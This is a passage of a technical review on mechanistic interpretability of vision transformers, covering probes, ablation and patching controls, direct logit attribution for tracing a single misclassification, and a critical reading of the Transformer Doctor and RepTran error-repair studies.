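Some components become active only when others fail. In language models, such backups have made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. They are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), single ablations identified eight known backup heads in GPT-2 only slightly better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Removing the main heads first and then looking for what had changed raised the score to 0.94. Copying in the other direction also helps. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases patching any one of several components flips a decision, although ablating any one of them does not.

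If an override is the more likely explanation, the analyst can patch the CLS token in block 6 and then run the count probe on it after blocks 7, 8 and 9. If the probe's prediction returns to the target image's count, later layers have replaced the copied information. If the prediction stays at the source image's count through the last block and the output still doesn't change, the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

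### When the answer changes

A changed answer shows that the later layers respond to the new state. It doesn't always show that the model works this way on ordinary images, because the model may never produce that state itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although both original states were natural. This is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved, but misleading if the new state activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs and happens to give the expected answer.

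Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such silent pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Measuring the distance from the altered state to its nearest natural neighbours didn't identify these interventions. On a pronoun task, this measure did worse than chance in every model, because the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural states than the others. A better test is to restrict the later neurons to their ranges in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect remains. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but unreliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

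The danger was greatest for interventions trained to change the answer, since training finds whatever route works. Lepori and colleagues found their colour and shape subspaces with a method of this kind. However, Liu and Chen found signs of the problem in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of trained intervention showed these signs in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task.

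Copying whole tokens is safer, but the combination of tokens can still be unnatural. In the counting study, object A's token comes from an image that also contains object B, so it brings information about B into an image where B's patches are empty. The change in the count shows that later blocks use this information, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it matters when B's own tokens are also present.

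Another problem with ablation is that any disturbance of the same size might do the same damage. To test this, Kousar and Zia compare mean ablation with a shuffled version. They compute the change that ablation makes to a layer's output, rearrange its coordinates at random, and apply the shuffled change instead. Shuffling keeps the change's length and location but not its content. In the first attention layer of DeiT-Small, ablation reduced accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled change reduced it by 10.1. In five of the model's 12 attention layers, ablation did significantly more harm than the shuffled change, by up to 4.2 points. Those five layers are the only ones where the comparison shows that the model needed what the layer had computed.

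### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The table applies only if the probe has passed its controls and the intervention had a larger effect than a random change of the same size. The examples come from the counting model.

| Decodable | Causal | Example | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | CLS token in the last blocks | The model probably uses the information, if the two images differ only in that property. |
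| Yes | No | Object tokens in the last blocks, CLS token in the middle blocks | The reading doesn't explain the answer. Look for copies and later overrides before calling the information unused. |
| No | Yes | Object tokens in the middle blocks | The state matters, but the probe may have the wrong label, too little data or too simple a form. Check that the patched state is plausible. |
| No | No | CLS token in the early blocks | Nothing links this state to the answer. The information may still be in other tokens, so test those before concluding that the network missed it. |

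## Locating the source of a wrong classification

An analyst can trace a single mistake by combining the classifier readout with interventions. The steps are to check the label, find where the wrong class begins to score highest, find which layer or attention head caused this, and change that component to see whether the prediction changes. This section uses the example of the impala that a ViT-B/32 labels as an ibex.

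### Checking the label

Some apparent errors are not errors, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several objects, and some of the labels are wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites an estimate that over 5.8% of the labels in the validation set are wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the 676 remaining mistakes of two strong models and found that 298 (44%) were correct answers, ambiguous cases or images with a faulty label. The share is presumably lower for weaker models, which make clear mistakes more often.

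*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a check that also works for a single image. Raters saw the image, the model's answer, the labels given as correct and example images of those classes. They then chose between "clear mistake", "not a mistake" and "undecidable". If a photograph labelled "monitor" also shows a desk, finding "desk" in its patch tokens does not explain an error, because both objects are present and the model can give only one answer.

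### Finding where the wrong class takes the lead

Let $e_r$ be the row of the final classifier for the right class, impala, and $e_w$ the row for the wrong class, ibex. Leaving out any classifier bias, the lead of the wrong class in the CLS token after block $b$ is

$$D^b = (e_w - e_r)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\mathrm{cls}}^b)$$

After the last block, this difference is the margin by which "ibex" beats "impala". It can change sign several times before then, so the important block is the one after which it stays positive. Readings from the first few blocks are weak evidence, because shuffling the CLS token between images there had no visible effect on the answers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the layer-to-layer change in a similar difference to check which layers push towards a wrong answer.

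The same kind of reading can compare two models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. In the early layers, the original and fine-tuned models gave the right class about the same probability. In a middle-to-late layer, the models tuned on the strongest blur began to give it a higher probability than the original did. The later layers are therefore the natural place to look for the original model's failure, but the cause could lie earlier and only become readable there.

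Next, the analyst computes the same difference for each patch token and plots the results as a map. In an aligned model, "ibex" might have the higher score on the horns, or only on the rocks behind the animal. The map is unreliable in an inverted model. Among the classifiers that Schaffer and colleagues tested, the inverted models were the two trained with SAM and the two smallest versions of DeiT.

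### Finding which layer or head put it there

The last state of the CLS token is a sum, so the final lead is a sum too. If $\sigma$ is the scale by which the final layer normalisation divides for this image, an update $u$ contributes

$$c(u) = (e_w - e_r)\cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (u - \bar{u})}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the update's coordinates and $\gamma$ holds the learned factors of the normalisation. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The token's starting value and some constants supply the rest of the lead. This method is called direct logit attribution, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the logit lens applied to the output of a single layer or head.

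Here is an invented example for the impala. Positive numbers favour "ibex".

| Block | Attention layer | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 8 | – | – | −0.6 |
| 9 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 10 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 11 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 12 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.0 |

"Ibex" overtakes "impala" in block 11, mostly through the attention layer. But where it overtakes depends on the order in which the layers add their contributions. An attention layer that added +0.9 in block 5 would add just as much to the final lead, even if "impala" stayed ahead for several more blocks, so large contributions are worth looking for at every depth.

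A large contribution may be normal for the class. If the attention layer in block 11 adds +0.8 on average for impalas that the model classifies correctly, its +0.9 here explains little of the error. If the MLP layer in block 12 usually adds −0.5 for those impalas, its +0.3 here is more unusual. The analyst should subtract the average over correctly classified images of the same class before deciding which layer to suspect.

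An attention layer's contribution can be split further by head and by patch, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the split by head to study a language model that often made mistakes with the letter A. The researchers had already identified a circuit with three heads. All three pushed towards the wrong answer, but one pushed much harder than the other two.

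Direct contributions leave out indirect effects. Suppose a head in block 7 copies information about the rocks into the patch tokens on the horns, and attention in block 11 moves it from there to the CLS token. The direct contribution of the head in block 7 is zero, because it added nothing to the CLS token.

Vilas and colleagues use the impala photograph to illustrate the importance scores that they also compared with linear probes. They read the CLS token after block $b$ and compute the cross-entropy loss $\ell^b$ for a chosen class, which is low when that class has a high probability. The importance of patch $i$ in a given head is then

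$$-\frac{\partial \ell^b}{\partial A_{\mathrm{cls},i}}$$

This estimates how quickly the class's score would rise if the CLS token attended more to that patch. One can compute maps for "impala" and "ibex" and compare them. Comparing the "impala" map with the actual attention weights can also reveal useful patches that the CLS token gave little weight.

Vilas and colleagues summed these maps over all heads and blocks of the ViT-B/32 and tested them by removing tokens. The maps did slightly worse than an established method. Removing the least important tokens first gave an average accuracy of 83.6%, against 84.5% for the established method (higher is better). Removing the most important first gave 41.3%, against 39.3% (lower is better). The gradient also treats each attention weight as independent, although the weights sum to 1, so more attention to one patch means less for others. For the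 impala, the maps suggest where to intervene, but Vilas and colleagues did not intervene on that image.

### Removing the suspected head

Suppose one head supplied +1.1 of the attention layer's contribution in block 11, and its average contribution over many images is +0.2. Replacing the head's output with its average output should lower the lead by 0.9, from 1.0 to 0.1. The model would still answer "ibex", even though no other head contributed more. The real effect can be larger or smaller, because later layers respond to the changed token.

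In language models, the predicted effect can differ greatly from the real one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics. When a Phi model computed determinants, one head added 2.89 to the lead of the wrong sign, more than any MLP layer did. Removing this head reduced the lead by only 0.46, and that effect disappeared in a second run. In a Gemma model, some late heads made no direct contribution to the lead, but removing them changed it because later MLP layers used their output.

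An analyst can also remove each head in turn instead of calculating contributions. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that sets a head's attention weights to zero and shows the new class probabilities. The main model in the study had 12 layers of 12 heads each.

Li and colleagues examined a photograph from the class "overskirt" for which the model's top two answers were kinds of fence. Removing head 9 of the last layer sharply raised the probability of "overskirt". They then zeroed only parts of the head's attention matrix and found that the attention between the CLS token and the patches was responsible for the effect. In this head, the CLS token attended strongly to a fence in the background.

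In a second photograph, the model correctly answered "sunglass" but also gave "jersey" a high probability. Removing head 10 of the last layer raised the probability of "sunglass", while removing head 9 lowered it. The CLS token attended to the jersey in head 10 and to the face in head 9. Head 9 contributed to the error in the first photograph but supported the correct answer in the second, so deleting it permanently could correct one error and cause another.

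These two cases are hand-picked. With 144 heads, removing one of them will always raise the probability of the right class more than removing the others, even if only by chance. A useful control is to remove the same head on correctly classified photographs of overskirts and on other photographs with fences. Li and colleagues also report that the probability of "overskirt" rose, but they don't say whether it became the top answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) studies irrelevant cues more systematically. It adds axis labels, titles and colour bars to the training images and examines how individual heads respond to them.

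Removing attention heads one at a time misses heads whose work another head can do. Li and colleagues found a head in an early layer that made every patch attend to the patch above it. Removing it greatly changed that layer's output but hardly affected the final answers, because a head in the next layer did the same job. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that removing single heads made little difference for most samples, so it removed 75% of the heads at once to estimate what each one contributes. For a single error, the analyst can remove the few heads that seem most likely to have caused it together, and compare the result with removing the same number of random heads.

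### What misclassified images have in common

Vilas and colleagues give figures for six models. In each one, the number of images with at least one last-block patch token that ranked the right class first was higher than the number of images the model classified correctly. The last column is a lower bound derived from the other two.

| Model | Right class first in at least one token | Accuracy | Minimum share of errors with such a token |
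|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 95.6% | 81.7% | 76% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.5% | 85.7% | 82% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.1% | 86.0% | 79% |
| MIIL | 95.5% | 86.3% | 67% |
| With alignment module | 96.3% | 85.0% | 75% |
| Averaging model | 98.5% | 84.1% | 91% |

ViT-B/32 misclassifies 18.3% of the images. Even if every correctly classified image contains a token that ranks the right class first, 13.9% of all images must contain such a token and still be misclassified. At least 76% of the misclassified images therefore contain one.

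In a misclassified image, some patch tokens may still rank the correct class first. To judge whether this is unusual, the analyst can count how often at least one patch token in a correctly classified image ranks the model's second choice first. If this happens almost as often as a token ranks the correct class first in misclassified images, the patch tokens of most images simply favour several similar classes, and finding the correct class among them does little to explain the error.

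In every model except the averaging one, the most active value vectors added by the second-to-last MLP layer promoted the right class significantly less often in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. Most models also showed a smaller difference in the late attention layers.

In models that classify from the CLS token, the second-to-last MLP layer is the last one whose updates to the patch tokens can still affect the answer, through the attention layer of the final block. A failure there could therefore cause an error directly. But an image with a small or blurred animal might give this layer weaker input, and the same difference would then appear without any fault in the layer. Vilas and colleagues compared groups of images without changing the value vectors, so their result fits both explanations.

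### Confusions between similar classes

Some confusions may be predictable from the classifier's weights. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, trained eight networks, including a ViT-B, on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. For every pair of classes, they measured the cosine similarity between the corresponding rows of $E$ and how often each network confused the two. They then built a graph from each set of measurements, keeping only the strongest links needed to connect the classes without loops, and measured what share of the links in the confusion graph also appeared in the similarity graph.

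This share was higher in networks whose most similar classes had a more specific category in common, such as "dog" instead of "animal". As a baseline, two random graphs of this kind with 100 classes would share about 2% of their links. The evidence for ViT-B is uncertain because the paper lists the same category depths for ViT-B and a ResNet under all five clustering settings, which looks like a copying mistake.

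Similar rows don't always belong to similar objects. In an EfficientNet, "coral reef" was close to "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, and to "bolete", a mushroom that grows in coral-like groups. The first link probably comes from shared surroundings and the second from appearance.

A high similarity between the impala and ibex rows would explain why the model mistook the impala for an ibex rather than an unrelated object. The rows are the same for every image, so their similarity cannot explain why the model misclassified this photograph but classified other photographs of impalas correctly.

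### Right answers in earlier layers

If an earlier layer gives the correct classification, using that layer instead might correct the error. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, measured how often this is possible. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on the CLS token of each of the 12 layers of the base DINOv2 model, using 16 image collections. The recovery rate is the share of images misclassified by the last probe that at least one of the 11 earlier probes classifies correctly. DINOv2 has no class labels of its own, so these are errors of the added probe.

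The rates ranged from 18% to 76%. The last column below gives the rate that 11 independent random guesses would achieve.

| Collection | Classes | Errors of last probe | Recovery rate | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,971 | 18% | 1% |
| Car models | 196 | 1,273 | 26% | 5% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 913 | 39% | 10% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 3,519 | 43% | 23% |
| Pets | 37 | 147 | 46% | 26% |
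| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 132 | 67% | 69% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 268 | 76% | 69% |
| Tissue samples (PCAM) | 2 | 4,202 | 69% | over 99% |

The highest correction rates are the least impressive when compared with guessing. With ten classes, guessing would correct about as many errors as the earlier layers did. On the tissue samples, the first layer alone corrected 43% of the errors, more than the eleventh layer did, but a coin toss would have corrected 50%. The layers' mistakes clearly overlap, since independent guesses would have corrected almost all the errors.

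The ImageNet rate of 18% is far above random guessing among 1,000 classes, but that is too low a bar. Even a weak probe can often narrow an image down to a group of similar classes. Suppose that the 11 earlier layers each had an independent 5% chance of being right on an error, as they would if they guessed among 20 similar classes. At least one of them would be right on

$$1 - 0.95^{11} = 43\%$$

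of the errors, although no layer had any reliable information about the right class. A better baseline uses images that the last layer gets right and counts how often an earlier layer picks the last layer's second choice. It includes both the similarity of classes and the overlap between layers.

Di Salvo and colleagues found that the recovery rate was higher when the corrections were spread more evenly over the layers (correlation 0.87 across the collections) and lower when pairs of layers differed more in their class scores on images both got wrong (−0.77). They conclude that the layers act as slightly different readings of one shared signal. The number of classes could explain part of the first correlation, because with few classes even uninformative layers correct many errors, and each corrects about as many as the others.

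### From a possible correction to a usable rule

Knowing that some layer is right helps only if one can identify that layer without the label. On ImageNet, the eleventh layer corrected 1,356 of the last layer's errors, but it was wrong on 10,667 images that the last layer got right. A rule for choosing between layers has to use the scores alone, and its value depends on both the errors it corrects and the right answers it overturns. It also has to be fitted on images other than those used to test it.

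In the experiments of Di Salvo and colleagues, simple rules for combining layers did worse than the last layer alone. The last layer reached an average accuracy of 89.5%, while averaging the probabilities of all 12 layers gave 88.4% and a majority vote gave 65.3%. Their own method, which trains a larger network on the CLS tokens of all layers together, reached 91.4%. But a network of the same design that used only the last layer reached 90.7%, so 1.2 points of the 1.9-point gain came from the larger classifier and 0.7 from the earlier layers. The earlier layers helped most with traffic signs (79.3% against 75.0%) and aircraft (79.6% against 75.4%).

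Di Salvo and colleagues report recovery rates only for the base DINOv2 model. For other models, they give the gain over the best single layer, which was at most about 1.7 points for label-trained models and over 6 points for the base CLIP model. Without the same-size comparison, we can't tell how much of these gains came from the earlier layers.

Averaging the layers' predictions can work on other images. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) trained linear probes on a frozen DINOv3 model for five medical tasks. Averaging the probabilities from all 12 layers beat the last layer in every task, for example by 76.8% to 71.1% on skin lesions and 69.8% to 59.4% on bone-marrow cells. These images differ greatly from the photographs DINOv3 was trained on, so its last layer may suit them less well. The probes also used the patch tokens, not just the CLS token. In their own classifier, Huang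 and colleagues add the class scores of all layers with equal weight to avoid overfitting.

In an older study of convolutional networks, a realistic rule for choosing among the predictions of different layers achieved little of the possible gain in accuracy. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six classifiers to earlier layers of a VGG-16 trained on 200 classes. At least one of the six or the final classifier was right on 75% of the images, while the final classifier alone was right on 59%. Their rule accepted the first answer whose probability passed a threshold, and it reached 60.4% accuracy at best. The correct answers that later layers overturned had an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so the rule usually rejected them.

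Disagreement between layers was a better warning of errors than low final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the differences between the final class probabilities and those of each earlier classifier. Only 5.5% of errors showed less disagreement than the average correct answer, whereas 24% had a higher final confidence than the average correct answer. Disagreement can therefore help to find likely errors in unlabelled images, but it can't show which of the competing answers is right.

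## Errors in combining information: the Transformer Doctor study

In *Transformer Doctor*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Hu and colleagues propose a general reason why vision transformers fail, rather than tracing a single mistake. They argue that research on the meaning of hidden states leaves errors largely unexplained, and that many errors are conjunction errors, in which the network extracts the right information but combines the wrong pieces of it.

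The term comes from the psychologist Anne Treisman's account of human vision, in which the visual system first registers features such as colour and shape separately, and attention then joins the features at one location into an object. If people briefly see a red X and a green O while attending to something else, they sometimes report a green X, combining the colour of one object with the shape of the other. Psychologists also found that a helpful cue can make people combine features more accurately, which gave Hu and colleagues the idea of guiding a network in a similar way.

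Showing a conjunction error in a network requires evidence both that the hidden states contain the right information and that a later layer combines it wrongly. The study looks only for wrong combinations and has no probes or other tests of whether the network had extracted the right features.

### Confident and unconfident images

Hu and colleagues compared images that a model classifies with high confidence to images that it classifies with low confidence. For each group, they examined the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the MLP weights $z_m$, which scale the value vectors. They give no confidence cut-off for either group.

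Each token attended mainly to its neighbours in shallow blocks, but nearly all tokens attended to the same few patches in deep blocks. Those patches lay mostly on the object in images the model classified with high confidence, while many lay on the background in images it classified with low confidence.

The MLP weights showed a similar contrast. In deep blocks, images of one class that the model classified confidently shared a pattern of active value vectors, and each class had its own pattern. The patterns varied among images of the same class that the model classified with low confidence. In shallow blocks, they varied even among confidently classified images.

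Most of this evidence is pictures of selected examples. The main quantitative test used a ViT and test images that it classified with low confidence, taken from ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers replaced the model's weights with "ideal" ones, block by block. The ideal attention weights came from hand-drawn outlines of the object, and the ideal MLP weights came from the average pattern in images of the correct class that the model classified confidently. Replacing weights in early blocks didn't help, but replacing them in late blocks clearly raised accuracy.

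The MLP half of this test is circular. A pattern taken from images the model confidently classifies as impalas already encodes the label "impala", so inserting it in a late block would raise accuracy regardless of what caused the error. A control would insert the typical ibex pattern into images of impalas that the model classifies correctly. If the model then classifies them as ibexes, the test shows only that late MLP weights control the output.

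The attention half is better evidence, because an outline shows where the object is but not what it is. But an outline could also help a network that had extracted only weak evidence from a small object. The plotted accuracies are between roughly 20% and 45%, so even with ideal weights the model got more than half of these images wrong.

Earlier in 2024, Chen, Jia and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, had reported similar patterns in *ViT-Calibrator*. They found that only a few coordinates of the last CLS token mattered for each class in a DeiT model. Accuracy rose when they kept only the coordinates relevant to each class and set the rest to zero. If the image's true label determines which coordinates to keep, this test also gives the model information about the correct answer.

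### The two corrective losses

Hu and colleagues then continued training models with two extra penalties. The first discourages attention to the background. For an image of class $k$, with $p_k$ for the predicted probability of that class and $A^h$ for the attention weights of head $h$, they compute

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial A^h},\,0\right)\odot A^h, \qquad L_{\mathrm{att}} = \sum_{i,j} \hat{A}_{ij}\,(1 - t_j)$$

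Here $H$ is the number of heads, and $t_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ contains part of the object and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore needs a foreground mask, which outlines the object.

The second penalty discourages MLP weights that don't fit the class. It needs a rule for each class, which the researchers derive from $S$ confident images:

$$\hat{z} = \max\!\left(\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z},\,0\right)\odot z, \qquad r_{nm} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \hat{z}^{(s)}_{nm} \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \sum_{n,m}\hat{z}_{nm}\,(1-r_{nm})$$

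A value of $r_{nm} = 1$ means that value vector $m$ normally supports this class in token $n$. In models that classify from the CLS token, the penalty applies only to that token. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{original}} + 10\,L_{\mathrm{att}} + 100\,L_{\mathrm{MLP}}$$

By default, both penalties act on the last block and $\tau$ is 0.15. Every training stage ran for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and used the AdamW optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.01. Applying the penalties one after the other worked best.

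For ImageNet-10, the researchers made the masks by outlining the object in the 10 images per class on which the model was least confident, 100 in all. For a 50-class subset and the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1K, they used existing outlines from ImageNet-S, which cover 10 images per class but only 919 of ImageNet-1K's classes. Those images were chosen at random, so on the larger datasets the attention penalty didn't specifically target low-confidence images. The images in the two CIFAR datasets were too small to outline, so the researchers used only the MLP penalty on them.

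Anyone reimplementing the class rules may need to rescale $\hat{z}$, a step the equations don't include. At a confidence of 99%, the probability rises at a rate of only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, per unit of class score, so few averages would reach 0.15. The researchers tested thresholds from 0 to 1, so they probably rescaled the values.

The penalty also fits the diagnosis poorly, because the maximum with zero keeps only weights that *raise* the probability of the correct class. If attention to the rocks makes the model more likely to label an impala "ibex", its gradient is negative and it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore trains the model not to use the background to reach the right answer, which may be useful, but only the ordinary classification loss acts on background attention that supports the wrong one.

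### Results on seven architectures

Hu and colleagues tested seven small architectures on five image collections. The control models trained for the same number of extra epochs without either penalty. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-1K:

| Model | Before | Control | Attention penalty | MLP penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 64.77% | 64.74% | 66.42% | 66.33% | 68.86% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 66.83% | 66.86% | 68.20% | 68.10% | 70.75% |
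| CaiT-XXS | 66.28% | 66.38% | 67.43% | 67.85% | 70.25% |
| TNT-Small | 67.25% | 67.23% | 68.34% | 68.52% | 69.97% |
| PVT-Tiny | 67.73% | 67.74% | 69.15% | 68.99% | 70.94% |
| Eva-Tiny | 72.51% | 72.58% | 74.08% | 73.85% | 75.45% |
| BeiT-Tiny | 70.46% | 70.51% | 72.21% | 71.72% | 71.98% |

ViT-Tiny gained the most, 4.09 percentage points. Extra training alone changed accuracy by at most 0.10 points, so it can't explain the gains. The gains on the other four datasets, recalculated from the printed accuracies, were 0.7 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100, 1.0 to 2.4 on ImageNet-10 and 1.4 to 2.7 on the 50-class subset.

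Five of the 35 gains printed in the main results don't match the accuracies beside them. Four are off by 0.2 points or less. The fifth is for BeiT on ImageNet-1K with both penalties, where the printed gain is 3.12 points but the accuracy rises by 1.52, from 70.46 to 71.98. If the 71.98 is right, BeiT did worse with both penalties than with the attention penalty alone. But in each of the other six models, the gain from both penalties was larger than the sum of the two separate gains. For BeiT that sum is 3.01, so a gain of 3.12 would fit the pattern, and the misprint may be in the accuracy.

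The ImageNet-10 results are less certain than those on ImageNet-1K. Outside the control rows, all 28 accuracies are multiples of 0.2, as expected from single runs on 500 test images (ImageNet has 50 validation images per class). Yet the researchers say that every result averages at least three runs. With 500 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.8 points, as large as most of the gains. Still, all seven models improved, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

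Transformer Doctor compares thresholds by the highest test accuracy reached at any time during training, which favours the setting whose accuracy fluctuates most. ViT-Tiny's best result in this comparison, 80.4%, equals its ImageNet-10 result with the MLP penalty in the main experiments, so the team may have selected the main results in the same way.

The baseline models also had a lot of room to improve. DeiT-Tiny's developers reported 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, more than the treated model reached in this study. It is not yet known whether the penalties would help a well-trained model, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

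### Do the gains confirm the diagnosis?

The penalties could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the errors that Transformer Doctor diagnoses. The attention penalty gives the model new information, since the control models never saw a mask. Other uses of the same masks, such as pasting the outlined objects onto new backgrounds, might help as much. The MLP penalty needs only class labels, so masks can't explain its gains. The study lacks a control that shuffles this penalty's rules between classes, so that impalas, for example, have to follow the pattern for teapots. If accuracy still rises with shuffled rules, the benefit comes from restricting the last layer in general and not from correcting wrong combinations.

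When the threshold $\tau$ is high, the rules allow very few value vectors, and the accuracy of ViT-Tiny on ImageNet-10 fell slightly below its starting value. Restricting the layer as much as possible therefore doesn't help, but a moderate restriction with the wrong rules might.

Another comparison counts against the idea that attention to the background is itself the error, because penalising that attention alone did not reliably help. When Hu and colleagues left out the gradient and penalised the average attention to the background, ViT-Tiny gained only 0.4 points on ImageNet-10 and PVT-Tiny lost 2.0. With the gradient, the two models gained 1.4 and 1.6 points respectively.

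The diagnosis also uses low confidence as a stand-in for error. But a model can be wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and the ViT was right on a fair share of the low-confidence images in the replacement test. To link background attention to errors specifically, one would need to compare right and wrong answers given with the same confidence. If the attention is equally strong in both, it is associated with difficult images in general.

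The difference in MLP weights between confident and unconfident images mostly reflects the confidence itself, because value vectors in the last block directly raise and lower class scores. A model that is confident about "impala" will usually have the vectors that promote impalas active there, while an unsure model will have a mixture. The irregular pattern, like the scattered attention, may therefore be a symptom of weak evidence from earlier blocks.

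The gains were generally larger on larger image collections. Hu and colleagues argue that models trained on few images fail mainly at extracting features, which leaves fewer conjunction errors to correct. The number of masks could explain part of the difference more simply, since ImageNet-1K had about 9,190 and ImageNet-10 had 100.

### Background attention in ordinary images

Models often attend to the background in images they classify correctly. In large models, some of this attention goes to artefact tokens, which store information about the whole image. Jiang and colleagues found that, across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the CLS token of an OpenCLIP model began to attend strongly to single patches right after the layer that creates the artefacts. When Ma and colleagues suppressed artefact tokens in the giant DINOv2 model, the CLS token kept relatively more of its attention on the foreground.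 *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* concludes more broadly that vision transformers routinely use irrelevant background patches to represent the content of the whole image. A CLS token that attends to a patch of sky may therefore be retrieving information about the animal in the photograph.

The size of the object matters as well. If an object covers 10% of the patches, a model that attends to all patches equally puts 90% of its attention on the background. Before comparing images, an analyst should divide the object's share of the attention by its share of the patches.

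In other cases, the attention falls on a second object. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows six images that DeiT-Small misclassified. In one labeled "hairdryer", the attention was on a Swiss mountain dog, and in another labeled "broccoli", it was on a bell pepper. If both objects are in the photograph, these are incomplete labels, not conjunction errors.

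Later work has also tried to steer attention towards objects. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) uses outlines during training to teach patches to attend to other patches of the same kind of object. In *FVG-PT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP models with learned text prompts and saw attention drift from the main object to the background in misclassified images. They report that more accurate models tended to show less drift. But they warn that too much focus on the object can hurt performance on classes absent from the tuning data, because backgrounds carry useful general knowledge. Their method therefore handles new classes separately, without the added focus.

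None of these findings shows that attention to the background caused a particular error. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention caused errors they had planted. They trained a ViT to classify handwritten digits but to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger pattern appeared. On 100 images where this attack worked, they set all attention to the trigger's tokens to zero, and only 3 images still produced the attacker's answer. When they instead zeroed the attention to other tokens, one at a time, the attack still worked on an average of 99.3 images.

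A trigger is a much simpler cause than a natural background, and the model had been trained to associate it with one answer, but the same experiment would still work on ordinary errors. In misclassified images, an analyst could block attention to the background tokens that receive the most, then count how many answers become correct. Blocking the same number of random tokens and repeating the test on correctly classified images would show whether the effect is specific to errors.

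### Repairing errors in the last MLP layer

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to the claim about MLP layers. It repairs chosen errors by changing a few weights in the last MLP layer of a base-size ViT. The method scores each of the layer's 3,072 intermediate neurons, giving high scores to those that vary differently in right and wrong answers and are strongly active in the wrong ones. These scores were much higher in the last block than in earlier ones. The method then multiplies each neuron's score by measures of how each connected weight affects the output and the loss, and searches for better values for the top-ranked weights.

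The team built 18 repair tasks from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, such as correcting one frequent confusion between two classes. Changing 472 weights in the last MLP layer, or 0.01% of the layer, corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors in new images, compared with 8.3% when the 472 weights were chosen at random. Editing this layer can therefore correct many errors, wherever in the model they begin.

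The repairs did more harm than is apparent from the percentages. On average, a repair made 1.5% of previously correct answers wrong. For the most frequent CIFAR-100 confusion, the repair corrected about 20 of 21 targeted test images but turned 0.9% of roughly 9,100 correct answers wrong, or about 82 images. Overall accuracy therefore fell unless the repair also corrected many other errors.

The experiment doesn't show that the selected weights caused the errors. A simpler variant without the neuron scores repaired the errors about as well when it changed the same number of weights, 472. The two methods mostly chose different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13 across all settings, where 1 would mean identical sets. If quite different changes correct the same errors, a successful repair doesn't identify one faulty part. Ishimoto and colleagues also don't interpret what the neurons represent,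 so a repair doesn't show whether the layer had added "ibex" too strongly or "impala" too weakly.

### Naming what the layer added

Projecting value vectors onto classes can supply those names. The MLP weights $z$ in *Transformer Doctor* are the coefficients of the value vectors that Vilas and colleagues projected with the model's classifier. Hu and colleagues write $W^{(2)}_m$ for the value vector $v_m$ and $Y$ for the layer's output. For one token with output $y$, multiplying by the classifier $E$ gives

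$$y = \sum_m z_m\,v_m \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad E\,y = \sum_m z_m\,(E\,v_m)$$

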